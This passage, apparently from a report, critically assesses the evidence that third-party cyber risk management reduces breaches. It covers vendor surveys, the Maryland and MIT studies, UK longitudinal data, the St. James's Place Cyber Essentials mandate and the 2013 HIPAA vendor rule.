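Confidence in assessments is also a poor proxy for programme maturity. ProcessUnity asked respondents to place their programme on a four-step scale, from informal to "optimized", and 48% chose one of the top two steps. Of the seven industries in the published tables, financial services has the lowest share in those two steps (42%) but the highest share that call their assessments effective (60%). The public sector ties for the highest maturity (50%) but has the lowest confidence (45%).

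Self-rated maturity is not very reliable either. In Forrester's *The State Of Third-Party Risk In 2022* (2022), most respondents who put their own programmes in the most mature group still described them as manual. ProcessUnity's top step requires automation, so the same programme could be at the top of Forrester's scale and well below the top of ProcessUnity's.

Of the firms surveyed, 51% do not measure whether their assessments are effective. Among the rest, the most common measure is an increase in the number of assessments completed (49%), while 20% look at whether corrective action worked. The listed options did not include a reduction in vendor breaches. Respondents' effectiveness scores are therefore usually impressions, and the high average score is about as informative as the high breach rate.

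ProcessUnity may already have the data for a much more useful comparison. In its 2026 survey, 41% of respondents said their organisation had no TPRM programme that involved assessments. In 2018 that answer ended the survey, but in 2026 these respondents seem to have stayed in the sample. If they answered the breach question, ProcessUnity could compare about 600 organisations that lack such a programme with about 860 that have one. The published tables don't separate the two groups.

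### How much assessment takes place

The 2026 survey's findings about the work itself are more believable because respondents have less to guess. A typical assessment takes four months or longer from launch to closure at 60% of organisations, and more than 40 hours of staff time at 63%. A backlog exists at 40% of organisations, most of which blame missing or incomplete answers from vendors and a shortage of resources. On average, 27% of vendors never answer a questionnaire.

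Coverage is low as a result. The average organisation assesses 36% of its vendors, and only 15% of organisations assess more than three-quarters of them. Vendors often start work before fixing the problems that assessments find. Only 16% of organisations complete at least 90% of the required fixes before onboarding, and 18% complete none.

Low coverage limits what assessments could achieve, but less so if the customer can identify its riskiest vendors. In the earlier illustration, assessing every vendor reduced by a tenth the chance that attackers compromise a vendor. If the customer assesses only 36% of its vendors and they are no riskier than the rest, the reduction is 3.6%. If those vendors carry four-fifths of the risk, it is 8%. Only 52% of organisations have a process for basing the frequency of assessments on the risk a vendor poses.

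Even these answers may be rough. By ProcessUnity's averages, an organisation assesses 951 vendors and has nine full-time staff to do it. Even if every assessment took the fewest hours in the range the respondent ticked, 951 assessments would be a year's work for more than 30 people. Firms with many vendors may spend less time on each, and 43% of organisations outsource part of the work. If neither explains the gap, a typical vendor's assessment must be several years old.

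Risk Ledger's *Every Link Matters* (2026) found much shorter times than ProcessUnity's survey. It asked 500 security and vendor-risk professionals in the UK how long they need for security checks on a new supplier, and only 12% said more than a month. Among ProcessUnity's respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 80% said that an assessment takes at least 30 days. Risk Ledger asked about checks before hiring, while ProcessUnity's question covered everything until the case is closed, which may explain much of the difference.

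### Breaches by maturity level

None of the surveys described here reports how many breaches firms had at each level of programme maturity. BlueVoyant's *The State of Supply Chain Defense* (2025) comes closest. BlueVoyant, a security company that sells supplier monitoring, commissioned a survey of 1,800 executives at firms with at least 1,000 employees. It found that 46% had "established and optimized" programmes and that 97% had suffered harm from a breach in their supply chain in the past year. BlueVoyant breaks down both figures by region and for some industries, but does not break down the harm figure by maturity.

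Regions with a larger share of mature programmes tended to have more breaches per firm. In the US and Canada, 54% of programmes were mature and firms averaged 3.9 breaches. In Asia-Pacific, 32% were mature and firms averaged 3.1. The UK had the highest average, 4.1, although its share of mature programmes, 45%, was between the other two.

The regional averages don't show that mature programmes cause breaches, or even that they fail to reduce them. Suppose firms with mature programmes average 3.5 breaches in North America and 2.5 in Asia-Pacific, while other firms average 4.4 and 3.4. Mature firms then have 0.9 fewer breaches in both regions, and the regional averages still come out at 3.9 and 3.1. This could happen if attackers were more active in North America, or if firms there noticed more breaches. BlueVoyant suggests better detection as a possible reason why the share of North American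 firms reporting harm rose from 89% to 99% in a year.

The figures by industry also show no clear link between mature programmes and fewer breaches. Defence has the most mature programmes (60%) but averaged 3.5 breaches, while retail had the lowest average, 3.1. Retail is also the industry where the most firms accept vendors' questionnaire answers without any outside check. BlueVoyant nevertheless says that the defence industry proves that maturity and internal support deliver the best outcomes.

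Risk Ledger, which sells a platform for sharing supplier assessments, found that 82.4% of its respondents had an incident in their supply chain in the past year. The share that call traditional TPRM very effective fell from 37.2% to 27.8% in a year. Risk Ledger interprets these figures as a sign that TPRM is useful but not enough, and it recommends the networked approach its platform provides. It does not report incidents separately for firms with better programmes. The trend in incidents is uncertain because the 2026 report gives the previous year's figure as 85%, while Risk Ledger's *Every Link Matters* (2025) gives 90%.

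KPMG, which sells TPRM services, surveyed 851 professionals for *Achieving resilience in third-party risk management* (2026). A third worked for organisations that had suffered financial loss or reputational damage in the past three years. Respondents with high-quality vendor data were much more confident in their programmes, but they rated both the data and their confidence themselves, and KPMG did not relate either to losses. The report also gives inconsistent figures for how many programmes are fully integrated with the company's wider risk management. The summary gives 18%, but a later page gives 71%, apparently because someone misread a chart about future plans.

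The surveys give widely different figures for how common vendor breaches are, mostly because their questions cover different things. Ponemon Institute's *The 2022 Data Risk in the Third-Party Ecosystem Study* (2022), a follow-up to the 2018 survey with a different sponsor, provides another, which VentureBeat reported.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute, 2018 | Vendor breach that led to misuse of the company's data | 1 year | 42% |
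| Ponemon Institute, 2022 | Breach through a third party | 1 year | 54% |
| BlueVoyant, 2025 | Harm from a breach in the supply chain | 1 year | 97% |
| ProcessUnity, 2026 | Breach or security incident caused by a third party | 1 year | 86% (without "unsure") |
| Risk Ledger, 2026 | Incident in the supply chain | 1 year | 82% |
| KPMG, 2026 | Financial loss or damage to reputation | 3 years | about a third |

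NCC Group's *The state of supply chain security 2025* (2025) reports that 45% of more than 1,000 respondents had a cyber security breach of any kind in the past year. If that is right for companies in general, far fewer than 45% had a breach caused by a vendor, and most of the figures in the table are much too high. Respondents to the other surveys probably counted attacks on their suppliers that did their own company little harm. KPMG's low figure fits that explanation. The 2018 question probably comes closest to measuring vendor-caused breaches in the sense that matters here, and its figure is less than half of BlueVoyant's.

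The recommended practices had spread little by the 2022 follow-up survey. In it, 36% of respondents evaluated all vendors beforehand, down from 40% four years earlier, and 43% reviewed their policies often, up from 42%. The breach rate rose from 42% to 54% over the same period. This rise is not evidence of whether the practices work, because their use hardly changed and the two samples came from different countries.

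The sponsors of all these surveys have similar interests. A company that sells TPRM tools or services benefits if readers believe that vendor risk management can work but that their own programme doesn't yet. This may explain why the reports present confidence and breach rates side by side without a table relating the two, though it doesn't mean that anyone invented the data.

ProcessUnity and BlueVoyant could publish that table from the answers they already have, showing breaches by programme maturity, number of vendors and size of firm. That would be a clear improvement, but the same people would still be grading their own programmes and reporting their own breaches. To get around that, researchers need breach records from a separate source, or at least repeated interviews with the same organisations, as in a panel survey run by the UK government.

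## Studies that match security practices to breach records

In 2017 a team at the University of Maryland compared organisations' security practices with outside breach records and found fewer breaches at organisations that set security standards for their suppliers. A team at MIT found that details of a company's supplier network help slightly in predicting breaches. A UK government survey, in which the same firms are interviewed more than once, suggests that incidents change whether firms assess their suppliers, though it relies on what firms report about themselves. None of these studies estimates how many vendor-caused breaches third-party risk management prevents.

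Few studies match security practices to breach records. The Maryland team first reviewed 789 articles and conference papers on predicting cyber security outcomes. Only 26 used data, mostly from laboratory experiments on individuals. *Counting the costs* (2025), a report on security metrics from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, still lists "unmeasured efficacy" as one of two basic problems for policymakers.

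### The Maryland study

*Cyber Risk Analytics* (Boyson, Corsi and Mann, 2017) describes a two-year project sponsored by two US agencies, NIST and the General Services Administration. The researchers recruited 153 respondents, mostly security, IT and risk managers, to fill in a 175-question self-assessment. Many skipped questions, so each question got between 40 and 100 answers.

The team then looked up the respondents' organisations in four breach databases and found 163 breaches from 2014 to 2017. It sorted them into four kinds: deficient access controls (57 breaches), behavioural breaches such as phishing (17), technical exploits such as hacks, and theft (including stolen computers).

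For each question, the team ran a negative binomial regression, a method for counts where most organisations have none and a few have many. In simplified form:

log(expected breaches in a year) = *b* × answer + adjustments for year, industry and firm

A negative *b* means that organisations that gave higher answers had fewer breaches. The adjustment for "firm" probably covers characteristics such as size, because if it gave each organisation its own baseline, the effect of an answer given only once normally couldn't be estimated. The team tested each question against all breaches together and against each of the four kinds, so every question had five chances to produce a result.

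Of the respondents who answered, 52% set and monitored security standards for their suppliers. These organisations had significantly fewer breaches overall, and fewer of every kind except theft. The table shows where this and other vendor-related practices were significantly linked to fewer breaches.

| Practice | All breaches | Access | Technical | Theft | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
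| Sets and monitors suppliers' security standards | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Maps its IT supply chain | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Quarantines and scans suppliers' code | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Ranks vendors of critical products and services | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Has secure procedures for vendors' access | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Monitors work at suppliers' sites continuously | – | yes | yes | – | – |
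| Uses NIST's supply-chain guidance | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Has a process for managing trusted vendors | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Makes key suppliers report major changes | – | – | – | – | yes |

The study found no significant link between secure procedures for vendors' access and breaches caused by deficient access controls. This is odd, because those are the breaches such procedures should mainly prevent. It did find a significant link for theft.

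Boyson and colleagues report a "negative association" between use of NIST's guidance, SP 800-161, and technical and behavioural breaches, meaning that more use went with fewer breaches. On a later slide, they call the guidance critical in reducing technical exploits.

The evidence for that is thin. Only 77 respondents answered the question, and 19 of them used the guidance frequently or extensively. The whole sample had 17 behavioural breaches, so a proportional share for the 77 would be about nine. If the guidance made no difference, we would expect about two among the 19 users. They would have none roughly one time in eight by chance, so even finding no breaches among them would not be convincing. The regression used all five levels of the answer, which gives more information than splitting respondents into two groups, but it can't make up for having so few breaches.

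Anti-virus software is a more extreme case because 97% of respondents had it. The team lists it among the practices that reduced breaches, but with at most 100 answers, the comparison group without it had three organisations or fewer.

### 875 tests

A result passes the usual 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. The study had 175 questions and five outcomes, so it involved at least 875 tests, and more if the team tested parts of questions separately. If none of the practices were related to breaches, about 44 of the 875 tests would still pass, and about 22 of those would point towards fewer breaches.

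The briefing's appendix lists 152 results, all pointing towards fewer breaches. If the tests were independent, chance would rarely produce more than about 31. The briefing doesn't state its significance level, but even at 10% the expected number from chance would be 44. So the simple multiple-testing objection, that someone who runs enough tests will always find something, does not explain the study's results.

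But the tests are far from independent, because they all use the same organisations and the same 163 breaches. An organisation that encrypts its data probably also documents its network and trains its staff. If a few disorganised companies happen to have a bad run, dozens of questions can pass at once. The expected number of false results stays at 22, but the actual number varies much more. For *n* tests that each have a chance *p* of a false result, where the outcomes of any two tests have a correlation of *ρ*:

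variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Nobody has published the real correlation, *ρ*. With *n* = 875 and *p* = 2.5%, the standard deviation is about 5 if *ρ* is zero and about 61 if *ρ* is 0.2. In the second case, 152 results would be only about two standard deviations above the average expected by chance.

To limit chance findings, the team highlighted only practices with significant results in several of the five breach categories. It required at least three categories for practices that identify risks or protect systems, and at least two for practices that detect or respond to attacks. If the categories were independent, the stricter rule would let through an average of 0.2 false results even if the team applied it to all 175 questions. If the categories always moved together, it would let through about nine. The true figure is somewhere between, because "all breaches" is the sum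 of the other four categories, so a strong link to one large category will often produce a link to the total. Eighteen practices met the stricter rule, which is more than either figure, though correlation between the questions could account for some of them.

The rule is less useful against confounding, and may even make it worse. A practice that works through a specific mechanism should reduce some kinds of breach but not others, so one that goes with fewer breaches of every kind is more likely to be a sign of a well-run organisation. Controlling remote connections to the network was significantly linked to all five categories, including theft, even though it can't prevent someone from stealing a laptop. Supplier standards had no significant link to theft, which is slightly better evidence that they work through a specific mechanism.

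The team could test the role of luck by randomly reassigning breach histories among the organisations, rerunning every regression, and repeating this a few thousand times. If the reruns rarely produced 152 or more favourable results, luck would be a poor explanation. Knowing how many practices had a significant link to *more* breaches would also help, since luck would produce about as many of those as favourable results, but the briefing lists none.

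### What the supplier result can mean

The study counted breaches of all kinds and did not record which ones vendors caused. If vendors caused 15% of the breaches, the share in Verizon's 2024 report, and supplier standards prevented half of those and no others, the standards would reduce total breaches by only 7.5%. If half the organisations set such standards, they would have about 75 breaches, against about 82 for the other half. Chance alone would produce a gap at least twice that size about a third of the time. Even if the standards prevented every vendor-caused breach, the effect would usually be too small for this study to detect.

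So unless vendors caused far more than 15% of these breaches, the significant result must come mostly from something other than safer suppliers. The obvious candidate is how well each organisation is managed overall. A hypothetical group of 100 organisations shows how this could produce such a result even if supplier standards prevented no breaches. Half are well run, average 0.5 breaches each, and 80% of them set supplier standards. The other half average 1.5 breaches each, and 24% of them set standards. Across the whole group, 52% set standards and there is about one breach per organisation, much as in the Maryland sample. Organisations with supplier standards would average 43% fewer breaches than those without.

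The team tested each question separately, so it could not rule this out. A regression that included supplier standards together with practices such as encryption and network controls would be a better test, but 40 to 100 answers are too few to separate the effects of many practices that are often adopted together. A "yes" on the self-assessment may also describe a practice that exists mainly on paper, a problem that other researchers have studied in hospitals.

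Some of the study's weaknesses would hide a benefit. As in the 2018 survey, respondents described their practices after many of the breaches had happened, so standards adopted because of a breach would look less effective than they are. Large companies tend to have more breaches and more formal programmes, so adjusting poorly for company size would have the same effect.

The breach records were far from complete. Of the 414 breaches the team found for all years, only 7% were duplicates from another database. If the four databases were about the same size and recorded breaches independently, such a small overlap would mean that together they held less than a fifth of all breaches. The databases probably specialise, which would reduce the overlap and make this estimate too low. But a dataset with so many gaps could easily miss more breaches at some types of organisation than at others.

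The University of Maryland's press release *UMD-Smith Delivers Pioneering Cybersecurity Research* (2017) presents the results as the first statistical evidence that certain practices can reduce specific breaches. In it, Boyson compares a future buyer of security products to a patient who gets a clinically tested product. This comparison overstates the evidence, because the organisations chose their own practices rather than being assigned them as in a clinical trial. The briefing itself is more cautious, noting that the small sample and gaps in breach data limit confidence in the results.

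The later journal article, *Defending digital supply chains* (Boyson, Corsi and Paraskevas, 2022), is also more careful. Its abstract reports that some sets of practices "strongly correlated" with better control of specific kinds of breach, and that there had been little evidence that supply-chain security practices work. A strong correlation is a reason to study supplier standards further, but the 2017 results don't give a company a figure for deciding how much to spend on them.

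### Predicting breaches from supplier networks

The MIT study, *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022), had a much larger sample of 38,345 companies in healthcare, oil and gas, and retail. Most of the data came from Bitsight, which sells security ratings based on what outsiders can observe, such as how quickly a firm updates its software. The researchers worked out who supplied whom from internet address records, links on websites and other public information. They combined Bitsight's breach data with a public database and found that 3.29% of the companies had a breach between May 2017 and May 2020.

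The team trained three machine-learning models on 70% of the companies and tested them on the other 30%, then repeated this with 20 random splits. It scored the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen company that had a breach than to a randomly chosen company that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Information in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
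| Sector and number of employees | 76.5% |
| The same, plus the company's own security ratings | 77.8% |
| The same, plus data on its suppliers and their suppliers | 78.8% |

Supplier data adds one percentage point, so the model gets about one more right out of 100 such pairs of companies. The abstract gives the improvement from supplier data as 2.3%, but that is the gap between the first row and the last, and more than half of it comes from the company's own ratings. Sector and size account for most of the model's accuracy.

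The number of products a company received from suppliers, with extra weight for riskier types, was one of the most useful predictors in the supplier data. The suppliers' size and average ratings for things like open network ports and desktop software also mattered. The model also used the number of fourth parties in manufacturing, healthcare, technology and law, and the number of breaches fourth parties had already suffered.

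None of these predictors measures vendor management. The dataset doesn't record whether a company sent questionnaires, negotiated contracts or limited its vendors' access. At most, then, the study could show that having riskier suppliers leads to more breaches, which would mean there is a risk for TPRM to reduce.

Hu and colleagues point out that the supplier data may reflect how complex a company's systems are, and that complex systems may be easier to attack whether or not a vendor is involved. The predictions therefore don't show that having fewer suppliers would reduce breaches. A company that moved its payroll from a vendor to its own servers would have one fewer supplier and a lower predicted risk score, but it would still have a payroll system to defend.

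The supplier data may also be correcting poor data on company size. The paper lists the ten companies whose risk ranking rose most when the team added ratings and supplier data to the basic model. Eight of them are recorded as having exactly 100 employees, which looks like a rounded or default value. One of those eight has 19,910 product connections, against an average of 461. If some of these companies are much larger than recorded, the number of suppliers is simply a better measure of size than the recorded number of employees.

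Healthcare suppliers raise a similar problem. A company with many of them is probably a healthcare company, and US privacy law requires healthcare companies to report breaches that other companies do not have to disclose.

The link with suppliers' own ratings is the most relevant to TPRM because customers can choose better-rated suppliers. But companies that are careless about their own security may also be careless about which suppliers they hire. Bitsight's ratings don't fully capture a company's own security, so part of that carelessness could show up in the model as a supplier effect.

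A better test would follow companies that switch vendors. Bitsight rates companies monthly, so researchers could check whether customers' breach rates fall after they move to better-rated vendors, compared with similar customers that keep theirs. If 1.5% of companies have a breach each year, detecting a one-quarter drop in that rate would take roughly 14,000 companies in each group. Researchers would still have to check what else changed at the companies that switched.

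### Firms that assess suppliers after an incident

The *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), follows UK businesses with at least 50 employees and charities with an income above £1 million. In the fifth wave, in summer 2025, 28% of businesses and 26% of charities said they had formally assessed the security risks of their suppliers in the past year. The share was 40% among businesses with 250 or more employees. These shares are much lower than those in the industry surveys, partly because those surveys tend to recruit people who already work on vendor risk.

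The survey's main advantage is that it interviews the same organisations more than once. DSIT pooled about 1,250 organisations that had given two interviews and grouped them by what they had experienced before the first one: no incident, an incident without consequences, or a harmful incident. It excluded phishing. An incident counted as harmful even if it only took up extra staff time.

DSIT then looked at which organisations had started assessing suppliers by the second interview and which had stopped. It reports the ratio of the two rates for each group. The third column below is calculated from that ratio.

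| Before the first interview | Rate of starting ÷ rate of stopping | Long-run share that assess suppliers | Harmful incident by second interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.2 | 17% | 16% |
| Incident without consequences | 0.4 | 29% | 30% |
| Harmful incident | 0.63 | 39% | 57% |

The ratio is about three times as high among organisations that had a harmful incident as among those that had none. That fits reverse causation, where incidents lead firms to build programmes. DSIT says that organisations with an incident were less likely to drop supplier assessments. The ratio alone can't show whether they were also more likely to start them, but either change would leave more of the affected organisations assessing suppliers.

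All three ratios are below 1, and DSIT concludes that organisations are becoming less likely to assess suppliers. That is probably a misreading. Overall, 16% started and 37% stopped, but these seem to be percentages of different groups: 16% of the organisations that had not been assessing, and 37% of those that had. If the rates stay the same, the share that assess suppliers settles where starts equal stops:

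long-run share = start rate ÷ (start rate + stop rate)

That gives 30%, close to the actual 28% and 26%. The same formula gives 72% for general security risk assessments, which 71% of businesses and 70% of charities in the survey had done. The share of organisations that assess suppliers is therefore probably stable, even though many start or stop doing so.

Reverse causation matters more because incidents recur. More than half of the organisations with a harmful incident before the first interview had another by the second, compared with 16% of those that began with no incident. If assessing suppliers had no effect and the long-run shares in the table applied at the second interview, 42% of the organisations that assess suppliers would have a harmful incident, against 35% of those that don't. A single survey would make assessments look useless or harmful. If assessments prevented 15% of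 harmful incidents, the survey would show no difference between the two groups.

Ponemon Institute's 2018 survey and the Maryland study found the opposite pattern, with fewer breaches at organisations that had stronger supplier practices. Reverse causation can't explain their results. If it affected them too, either another bias outweighed it or the practices do reduce breaches.

In the UK data, some of the difference between organisations with and without incidents may come from size, because large businesses have more incidents and also a higher ratio of starting supplier assessments to stopping them. Size can't easily explain all of the difference, because the lowest ratio for any type of organisation is 0.33, for medium-sized businesses, well above the 0.2 for organisations with no incident. The answers may also be unreliable. It is hard to believe that 37% of organisations gave up supplier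 assessments between two interviews, and some of the apparent change may come from a different person answering, or the same person interpreting the question differently.

DSIT could use the same interviews to test whether organisations that assessed suppliers at the first interview had fewer harmful incidents by the second. One of the survey's stated aims is to examine how security practices relate to later incidents, but the fifth-wave report doesn't make this comparison for supplier assessment. With about 1,250 organisations, the comparison could reliably detect a fall of about eight percentage points, for example from 38% to 30%. To produce a fall that large, supplier assessments would have to prevent about a fifth of all harmful incidents, which is unlikely if suppliers cause only a minority of them.

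Drop-out would complicate the comparison. Of the 1,046 organisations that agreed after the fourth wave to take part again, only 556 took part in the fifth. Some interviewees also suspected that suppliers had kept incidents quiet.

A longer panel would help with timing, but unless a regulator or a powerful customer set the date, organisations would still choose when to start assessing suppliers, often because something had just gone wrong.

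## What happened when suppliers were made to meet a standard

In the best-known case, a British wealth manager reports about 80% fewer security incidents after it required its partner businesses to pass a technical audit. The largest case is a 2013 US rule for health-care vendors. The two main studies of vendor breaches around the time it was introduced reach different conclusions about whether it worked.

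### The St. James's Place mandate

St. James's Place (SJP) sells pensions and investments through more than 2,800 independent advice businesses. Some have one or two people and others more than 300. All carry the SJP brand and deal directly with its clients. In an interview with IASME, which runs the UK government's Cyber Essentials certification scheme, SJP's divisional director of cyber security, Matthew Smith, described what the company did.

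SJP began to require Cyber Essentials Plus from these partners in 2023, according to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*. The scheme covers five technical controls:

- firewalls that let in only the internet connections a business needs
- computers set up securely, without unnecessary services
- user accounts that give people only the access their work requires
- protection against malware
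- prompt installation of security updates

At the basic level, a business assesses itself against these controls, and a certification body reviews its answers. At the Plus level, an assessor also tests a sample of the business's systems to check that the controls are in place. Both certificates last a year. SJP chose Plus because of the audit. The UK had over 300 certification bodies, enough to audit thousands of small businesses.

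SJP also tried to persuade its partners by speaking at regional events, running webinars and training, and launching a website about the programme. Over 1,600 businesses passed within six months. Smith reports that security incidents across the network have fallen by around 80% since 2023 and credits the controls and practices that came with the certificate.

The UK government now uses this figure to promote similar mandates. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) features it on its *Cyber Essentials* page. Companies that sign the *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026) promise to audit how many of their suppliers hold a certificate and to take a "risk-based approach" to requiring one. The pledge's information pack calls the scheme "proven to be effective" and mentions a reduction of up to 80% at "some organisations" that have required it of third parties, but it links only to the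 SJP case.

The pledge also accepts the basic certificate, while SJP required Plus. Smith considers the audit critical and says it gave SJP far more assurance than the basic certificate would have. So even if the 80% figure is right, it is not evidence for a mandate that lets suppliers assess themselves.

### How much of the 80% came from the audits

SJP's figure is a before-and-after comparison with no comparison group. If attacks on small financial firms fell over the same period, or if 2023 was an unusually bad year, incidents would have dropped without any audits. Companies often start security programmes after a bad year, so the second possibility is serious.

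The interview gives no incident counts, so the 80% fall could be from 50 incidents to 10 or from 5 to 1. A fall from 50 to 10 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But if six incidents occurred over two equal periods and the underlying rate had not changed, the second period would have one or none about one time in nine. A network of 2,800 businesses probably had more than five incidents a year, but SJP could settle this by publishing the numbers.

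SJP hasn't published its definition of an incident either. If it counts every malicious email that a partner reports, the total depends partly on how willing partners are to report. Training may have made them more willing, in which case the true fall was larger than 80%. But a business that has to stay certified might also avoid reporting minor incidents, which would make the true fall smaller.

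SJP taught its partners about attacks at the same time as it required the audits, so the figure measures the combined effect. A customer that requires audits without the training shouldn't expect the same result.

The first 1,600 businesses make up 57% of the network. Unless they had more than their share of incidents, preventing every one of their incidents would have cut the total by only 57%, which is less than the full fall. Smith implies that the other businesses have since passed too, but SJP hasn't published when they did.

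SJP's partners also differ from ordinary vendors because they sell SJP's products under its name and use its IT systems. They can hardly refuse a requirement that SJP's chief executive supports, whereas a software company with thousands of customers can. SJP is more flexible with its outside suppliers. It asks for recognised certificates where the risk justifies them and steers lower-risk suppliers without one towards Cyber Essentials. It reports no incident figures for any of its outside suppliers.

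A customer with enough leverage can get more than 1,600 small businesses through a hands-on audit in six months, which is much more than most vendor programmes achieve. The audits probably prevented some incidents, because a business can't pass without having controls in place that block common attacks, but the size of the effect is unknown. The effect is on *p*, the chance that attackers compromise a vendor, and not on how far an attacker could get from a partner into SJP's own systems.

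SJP probably already has the data for a much better estimate. Its partners passed at different times, so each month it could compare the incident rate among businesses that had passed with the rate among those that had not yet passed. Businesses that passed early may be better run, but SJP could check that by comparing the incident rates of early and late passers before the programme began.

### The certificate and the kind of firm that seeks one

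There is good technical evidence that the five controls work against the attacks they were designed for. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites two studies by Such and colleagues. In the first, the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. In the second, they fully mitigated 69% and partly mitigated another 29% of 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms.

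These results apply to a limited kind of attacker. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the scheme's designers chose the controls to stop attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools, and DSIT notes that the scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks. The studies also tested the controls themselves, so they don't show a customer what happens when it demands a certificate from a supplier.

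Pye Tait Consulting, which carried out the impact evaluation for DSIT, did not try to measure successful attacks, because they may be rare and victims may not disclose them. Instead, it asked certificate holders for their opinions, and 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. The survey covered 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had.

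The evaluation can't separate the certificate's effect from existing differences between firms that seek one and firms that don't. Among certificate holders, 26% also used ISO 27001, a more demanding security standard, compared with 11% of the other group. Pye Tait did not match similar firms across the two groups. Certificate holders also thought it very likely that they would have put the five controls in place anyway, with average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10, so if they are right, the certificate itself changed little.

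Companies that assess themselves may be overconfident. When Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, assessed itself, it believed it already met about 90% of the requirements. When it later went for Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor found problems, which Marl then fixed. Another company learned through the scheme that 500 to 600 of its machines were at the end of their supported life. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that an outside test can find weaknesses that a self-assessment misses.

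In an earlier survey that DSIT cites, 50% of certified organisations said they had been targeted by an attack in the past year, compared with 24% of uncertified ones. DSIT attributes the difference to certified organisations being better at noticing attacks. They may also be more attractive targets, or seek certification because they have been attacked.

The evaluation included one question directly about suppliers. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supply-chain risk, while 35% had not and 57% found it too difficult to say. DSIT published the evaluation on 23 October 2024. In a speech launching it that day, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Feryal Clark, then the minister for cyber security, said that organisations which require their third parties to hold the certificate "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The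 evaluation does not support such a confident statement.

Clark also said that the government could now prove that the scheme improves security, because certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. An earlier version of the comparison, based on claims from 2022, gave 80%. DSIT says this version compared organisations with the same insurance policy, which is better than comparing organisations with different policies. But neither DSIT nor Clark gives the number of policies or claims, or mentions adjusting for the organisations' size or industry.

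A gap of 92% means that uncertified organisations claim 12.5 times as often as certified ones. For carelessness alone to explain that gap, careless firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as common among the uncertified as among the certified, and claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful firms. Differences in management are unlikely to be that large, so the certificate or its controls may well explain part of the gap.

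Differences in who claims could explain another part of the gap. Organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get free insurance with their certificate. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* gives the policy's limit as £25,000 and lists fraud and electronically stolen money as exclusions. If many of the certified organisations in the comparison hold this free policy, some may forget they have it or decide a small claim isn't worth the trouble, which is less likely when a firm has paid for its cover.

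A separate survey of firms, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), found a similarly large gap, estimating that using four basic precautions lowers the chance of a cyber incident from 69% to 21%. This makes it more plausible that basic controls prevent many incidents, but these firms also chose their own precautions.

A better test of the scheme would use firms that did not choose it. Since 2014 the UK government has required the certificate for some central government contracts, particularly those involving personal information. In the evaluation, 35% of certificate holders gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified. Researchers could track these firms' insurance claims from before the requirement onward and compare them with claims by similar firms whose contracts did not require a certificate.

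### Field experiments that warned firms

The review of 18 studies found no randomised trial of a security control, but researchers have run randomised experiments on the effect of information. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, researchers scored 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions by how much spam their networks sent and how many phishing websites they hosted, which may both be signs of poor security. They then told a randomly chosen half of the firms, by email and on a website, how they ranked against their peers.

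Among firms that were not web hosts, the warnings led to a marginally significant fall in phishing websites. This is some evidence that firms act when an outsider points out a weakness, as vendor assessments rely on them to do. But the experiment measured signs of poor security, not breaches, and the warnings came from researchers who had no contract with the firms. A customer can threaten to leave, so its warning may have more effect.

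It isn't clear how much it matters who sends a warning. Hennig and colleagues (2026), who notified the owners of compromised websites, say that earlier research on such notices conflicts on this point. An experiment in which real customers sent the warnings would be more relevant to TPRM. It would also be cheap, because many customers already buy security ratings of their vendors and could choose at random which vendors to warn.

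### The 2013 rule for US health-care vendors

US privacy law has long required hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities" to protect patients' records. Their vendors, which the law calls "business associates", originally had security duties mainly through their contracts. The US health department's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) made vendors directly liable for many of the same requirements and gave them until 23 September 2013 to comply.

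The date allows a before-and-after comparison, with hospitals as the comparison group because they were already liable. In *Profiles in patient privacy protection*, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) used 1,819 breaches from late 2009 to January 2017, each affecting more than 500 people, and concluded that the rule prevented 165 breaches at vendors. Their journal version, with data up to August 2017, raises this to 180.

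In Yaraghi and Gopal's data, breaches at vendors fell from 3.57 a month to 2.84, a change that was not statistically significant. Over the same period, breaches at health-care providers rose from 13.27 a month to 22.57. Yaraghi and Gopal assume that vendors would have followed the providers' trend without the rule, so 93% of the difference they found comes from the rise at providers.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on what "the same trend" means. The table applies three assumptions to their monthly averages over the 40 months after the deadline.

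| Without the rule, vendor breaches would have… | Expected a month | Actual | Prevented in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| stayed at their earlier average | 3.57 | 2.84 | 29 |
| risen by the same percentage as at providers | 6.07 | 2.84 | 129 |
| risen by the same number as at providers | 12.87 | 2.84 | 401 |

The last row corresponds to the study's difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. It assumes that without the rule, vendor breaches would have more than tripled while provider breaches rose by 70%, which is hard to believe. The two groups were also already diverging before the rule. The figure of 165 comes from a different method that projects the earlier divergence forward. With that method, the extra divergence after the deadline is significant only at the 10% level. The best evidence for the rule is that monthly vendor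 breaches were rising slightly before the deadline and declined afterwards.

A newer study, *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026), finds no such benefit in 6,612 breaches from the same government records. Vendors were involved in 22.1% of breaches up to the end of 2013, 20.9% from 2014 to 2019, and 36.6% from 2020 to 2025.

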